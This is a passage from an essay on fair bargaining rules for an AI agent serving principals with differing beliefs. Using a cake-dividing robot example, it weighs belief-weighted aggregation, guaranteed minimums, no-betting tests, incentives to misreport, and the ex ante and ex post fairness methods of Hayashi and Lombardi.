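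|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 20 | 20 and 20 | 20 |
| Full bet on the colour | 27 | 30 and 0 | 15 |
| Bet that guarantees the loser a quarter | 23.5 | 25 and 10 | 17.5 |
| Machine that averages both owners' beliefs | 20 | 20 and 20 | 20 |

With the guarantee, each owner expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5.

A rule that considers only the worse-off owner can favour either the full bet or the even split. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a paper on choosing sites for public facilities, distinguishes the highest cost that anyone expects from the expected cost to whoever ends up worst off. For the cake, the first measure becomes the lower of the two owners' expectations, which is 27 for the full bet, 23.5 for the bet with a guarantee and 20 for the even split. The second becomes the amount the worse-off owner actually gets, which is 0, 10 and 20 respectively. This reverses the ranking, and these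 amounts don't depend on anyone's beliefs about the colour.

The differences grow if the robot divides many cakes. Suppose 90% of them are red, as Alice expects, and the owners make a new bet on each one. Bob averages 3 per cake from the full bet and 11.5 from the bet with a guarantee. The belief-weighted rule, applied to the whole series, is harsher on Bob than separate bets because the weights carry over from one cake to the next. If each owner keeps expecting their own colour, two red cakes raise Alice's weight to 81 times Bob's. She then gets all of the third cake, even if it is green.

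### Eight requirements

The cases suggest eight properties people might want in a bargaining rule. As before, Eᵢ[Uᵢ] is principal i's expected utility under its own credences, and dᵢ is its disagreement payoff.

1. *Better than the disagreement point:* every principal expects more from the agreement than from having none, so Eᵢ[Uᵢ] > dᵢ for each i.
2. *Efficiency ex ante:* the agreement is Pareto optimal by the principals' own credences.
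3. *No pure betting:* every change of arrangement passes the no-betting test, so a single shared belief could justify it to everyone involved.
4. *A guaranteed minimum:* each principal gets at least a fixed amount mᵢ in every possible course of events, so Uᵢ ≥ mᵢ always and not only on average.
5. *Shared information:* before signing, each principal learns what the others have observed that bears on the agreement, and revises its credences.
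6. *Honest reporting:* no principal can raise its own expected utility by misstating its credences, values or disagreement point.
7. *Comparable negotiators:* if the principals swapped AI negotiators, none of them would get a better or worse deal.
8. *Room to revise:* the agreement states who can reopen it, on what grounds and for how long.

Critch ranked six unsolved problems by estimated difficulty. The easiest was keeping everyone above the disagreement point. Trading information ranked third and honest reporting fifth. The hardest was developing a decision theory for machines that others can copy or simulate.

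### What a guaranteed minimum costs

Suppose the agreement guarantees the loser of the cake bet a share s, up to half the cake. The winner's share is then worth 30 − 20s and the loser's is worth 40s, so each owner expects

0.9 × (30 − 20s) + 0.1 × 40s = 27 − 14s

Any guarantee therefore leaves both owners worse off, judged by their own credences, which conflicts directly with ex ante efficiency. A guaranteed quarter leaves each of them 3.5 worse off.

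A guarantee can also conflict with the need to beat the disagreement point. If each owner could get 23 by leaving, the guaranteed share has to be below 2/7, or about 29% of the cake, so a guarantee of a quarter is low enough.

The more confident owners are, the more the guarantee seems to lower the value of the bet. A guaranteed quarter lowers the bet's expected value to each owner by 4.85 when both are 99% confident, but would raise it by 2.5 if both thought the colours equally likely. Owners will therefore resist the guarantee most when they are surest, which is also when a mistaken owner stands to lose most.

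The guarantee has to cover what people get, and a minimum priority weight would be a poor substitute. In the original example, an owner gets nothing with a weight just below 1/3 and half the cake with a weight just above it. A minimum weight of 30% would therefore not guarantee an owner any cake, while a minimum of 35% would rule out the bet.

Some philosophers would accept this drawback. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) reports an argument by Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve that what matters is whether people agree after the uncertainty is resolved. Two lotteries can look equally good to everyone in advance even though only one risks a terrible result for somebody. People are separate individuals, so one person's gain does not make up for another's loss.

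Repetition weakens this argument when losses are random. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) defends fairness on average for allocations that happen many times, since good and bad luck can then even out. But losses from bad predictions don't even out, because if Bob is wrong about the colours, dividing more cakes only makes his losses more certain.

Researchers on fair division also look for compromises, which they call "best of both worlds" methods. According to *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, these methods are exactly fair in expectation and approximately fair in every actual result. They rely on lotteries, whose odds are easier to agree on than a single choice such as the colour of a cake.

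Unlike the other requirements, a guaranteed minimum limits the damage from a bad forecast, a weak negotiator or a successful lie without anyone having to find out which of them caused the loss. It works best for things the parties can divide, which they can't do with a decision to deploy an AI system.

But it doesn't stop people from betting. The bet with a guaranteed quarter fails the no-betting test against an even split, just as the full bet does.

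### Betting and information

Blume and colleagues prove that the conflict between efficiency and a ban on betting extends beyond cakes to any single good that people share, if they value each extra unit less than the last. If two people who both receive some of the good disagree about the probability of any course of events, an allocation that is efficient by their own beliefs is inefficient whatever the true probabilities are.

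By contrast, if an allocation is efficient under the true probabilities, no one's share depends on an irrelevant event such as the colour of a cake. If everyone is also equally patient, no one's share shrinks towards zero. In this model, a rule based on one shared belief would therefore give each person some minimum automatically, although it could be very small.

Sharing information may reduce the conflict by leaving people with less to bet on. But too much information before signing can prevent a good deal. If the United States and China had a perfect forecast of which of them would win their race, they would have nothing left to gain from sharing resources. The rule should therefore require the parties to share what they already know, but not to resolve every uncertainty before they sign.

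### Honesty and negotiating skill

Averaging beliefs removes the bet on the cake, but it gives people a different reason to lie. Suppose the robot has to choose a bakery before it knows which one is open. Alice gives the nearer bakery a 60% chance of being open and Bob gives it 20%, so the average of their honest reports is 40%. If each wants the robot's estimate to be as close as possible to their own, Alice will say 100% and Bob will say 0%, and the average will be 50%.

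*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) shows that with two possible outcomes, this game always ends in a kind of median. For two people, it is the middle of three numbers, which are their two true credences and 50%. Exaggeration therefore does limited harm here, although the robot's final credence matches neither owner's and differs from the average of their true credences.

Private disagreement points cause more serious problems. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) proves that if any combination of disagreement payoffs is possible, no mechanism can be both efficient and egalitarian (giving both parties equal gains). If the two payoffs are also independent, an egalitarian mechanism produces a deal only when both parties have the worst possible disagreement payoffs. A mechanism that gives more to people with better disagreement payoffs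 tempts everyone to overstate theirs, and it has to let some talks fail to discourage this.

A formula for the priority weights would leave negotiators with less to argue about. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) studies one such rule. The rule rescales each person's utilities so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1, adds up the rescaled utilities and averages everyone's beliefs. Nobody can gain by reporting utilities in larger units or get a higher weight by negotiating better.

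As in the earlier urn example, averaging can give the wrong answer when people have private information. Suppose three horses are racing. Alice has learned that the first is lame and Bob has learned that the second is, so each gives the third a 50% chance. Their average is also 50%, although together they know enough to be certain that the third will win. Multiplying their credences and rescaling gives the right answer, 100%. But that method lets anyone rule out a possibility for the whole group by giving it a credence of zero.

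### Room to revise

Bets help keep people together only if the loser sticks to the agreement. Critch and Russell suggested that contracts should settle bets more openly, but only on this condition. They also noted that principals usually keep some control over an agent after creating it, which their theorem leaves out.

An agreement can survive a limited right to reopen it. Suppose the loser of the cake bet has a probability r of getting the agreement reopened, in which case the robot cuts the cake in half. When signing, each owner would expect 27 − 7r. If each could get 23 by leaving, they would still sign as long as r was below about 57%. At r = 50%, each expects 23.5, the same as from the bet with a guaranteed quarter. But the loser would still have a 50% chance of getting nothing, so the guaranteed quarter gives better protection for the same expected value.

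Revisions can also get around a ban on betting. Blume and colleagues point out that the no-betting test can approve a change from one agreement to a second, and from the second to a third, while rejecting a direct change from the first to the third. For example, suppose Alice and Bob care only about money and have the same beliefs about the cake as before.

- Alice makes an investment that gains $10 if the cake is red and loses $20 if it is green, and pays Bob $1 to agree. Both expect to gain, and both still would if they shared her credence, so this passes the test.
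- Bob later makes the opposite investment and pays Alice $1. This passes too, because both would gain if they shared his credence.

Together, the two investments lose $10 whatever the colour, and no shared belief would make both owners want the combination. An agreement that bans pure bets must therefore compare each revision with the original terms as well as the latest ones.

### Writing fairness into the utility functions

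A defender of the belief-weighted rule can reply that many of these conflicts disappear if the owners' utility functions include their dislike of unequal outcomes. Critch's theorem then applies to the new utilities.

This works well for some kinds of fairness. Suppose the robot can cut the cake anywhere, and inequality lowers the value of the outcome to each owner by 7 times the square of the difference between their shares. Giving one owner the whole cake then lowers the value to each by 7, while dividing it into three quarters and one quarter lowers it by only 1.75. The full bet and the even split are now worth 20 each, and the bet with a guaranteed quarter is worth 21.75. With equal starting weights, the belief-weighted rule chooses exactly that bet, so the guarantee is now efficient.

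The guarantee also holds when both owners are overconfident. If both were 99% sure of their colour, the loser would still get about 15% of the cake. A dislike of inequality still matters to people who are sure they will win, unlike the fear of losing.

The defence weakens as the weights shift. After many observations, Alice, the better predictor, might have nearly all the weight. If she dislikes inequality as much as before, the robot gives Bob about 14% of each cake, but only because of her dislike. If only Bob dislikes inequality, he gets almost nothing, however strong his dislike. In the long run, a dislike of inequality therefore protects the worse predictor only if the better predictor shares it.

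Allowing utilities to span a wider range also gives people more room to lie. Suppose Bob reports his credences honestly but falsely claims that getting no cake would be worth −80 to him. With equal starting weights, the robot would then cut a red cake in half but still give him all of a green one, so Bob's expected utility would be 29 and Alice's 18. Rescaling both owners' utilities to run from 0 to 1 would stop this lie from working, but it would also understate the needs of someone who really faced a disaster.

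The defence fails completely for some preferences about procedure. *On the fair division of a random object* traces the study of fairness under uncertainty to a paradox that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967. Suppose nobody can cut the cake and the owners have equal weights. Giving it to Alice scores 15, and so does tossing a coin for it, yet many people would say the coin toss is fairer. Expected utility theory can't capture this if the utilities cover only who gets the cake, because the value of the toss is an average of its two results and so can't be higher than both.

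Recording the toss as part of the outcome would allow winning a toss and simply receiving the cake to have different utilities, but a record of what happened doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. If the cake is red, a robot that bets on the colour and a robot that always favours Alice both give her all of it, so their records are identical. Bob's utility function must then assign the two records the same value, even if he accepts the bet and resents the favouritism.

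The theorem's proof assumes that the value of choosing randomly between two policies is the average of their values. This assumption can be false if Bob cares about the policy itself. The set of possible agreements may then no longer be convex, and some efficient agreements may not be reachable with fixed starting weights.

A utility function also can't settle whose judgement should count. Bob may hate the thought of ending up with nothing, but the robot uses Bob's own credences to calculate how likely that is. Since he is 90% sure of green, the robot gives the outcome he fears a weight of only 10%. If he complains that nobody should have relied on his forecast, changing his values won't address the complaint. The rule would have to use somebody else's credences, and then it would no longer be the belief-weighted rule.

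### Proposals that combine several requirements

Earlier researchers found it hard to turn theories like these into agreements. Critch told Filan that during the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, commissioned the game theorists Aumann and Thomas Schelling, among others, to design ways for countries to give up nuclear weapons, and that by their own account they failed.

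*Fair social decision under uncertainty and belief disagreements* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2018) comes closest to combining fairness with disagreement about facts. An earlier version, *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* (2016), treats the problem partly as a question of how responsible people should be for their own beliefs.

The ex ante method first calculates each person's expected utility, using the most pessimistic belief in a range that society chooses for that person. It then adds up the results, giving more weight to people with lower expected utility. The ex post method first combines people's utilities within each possible state of the world, giving more weight to whoever is worse off in that state. It then averages across states, using the most pessimistic belief in a range chosen for society as a whole. Both methods require utilities that can be compared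 between people.

For the cake, the ex ante method ranks the full bet highest if society accepts each owner's credence. Both owners expect 27, so there is no inequality in expectations to correct, even though one of them is certain to get nothing. If society is slightly sceptical and gives each owner a 70% chance of being right, the full bet is worth 21 and still ranks highest. If society gives each owner only a 10% chance, the full bet is worth 3, the bet with a guaranteed quarter is worth 11.5, and the even split ranks highest. The ex post method ranks the even split highest whatever the credences, because no other division has a higher total or a higher minimum.

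A rule can't easily combine the ex ante and ex post methods. Hayashi and Lombardi cite proofs that a rule that gives the same answer in both orders of calculation must add up utilities and ignore inequality. They also show that the ex post method can't include society's own dislike of inequality if it respects every preference that people share ex ante. They therefore use a weaker condition, adapted from Gayer and colleagues. Society has to follow a shared preference only if the preferred option is at least as good for every person under every person's beliefs. The full bet fails this condition because, by Alice's credences, it gives Bob only 3.

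Blume and colleagues simulate restrictions on trade under many possible true probabilities and measure how often each restriction makes everyone better off, makes the worst-off person better off, or raises a weighted total. In a simple example, two people have logarithmic utility, and one gives a state a 60% chance while the other gives it 40%. An even split is better for both than their bets only if the true chance is between about 45% and 55%. For the cake, the range is much wider, from 1/3 to 2/3. Banning small bets between people who nearly agree may therefore do less to help both sides than banning large bets.

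These proposals assume that somebody already knows what people believe and value, so they don't address whether people report honestly or how negotiators differ. They also have no disagreement point, so they could recommend an even split when both owners would rather leave.
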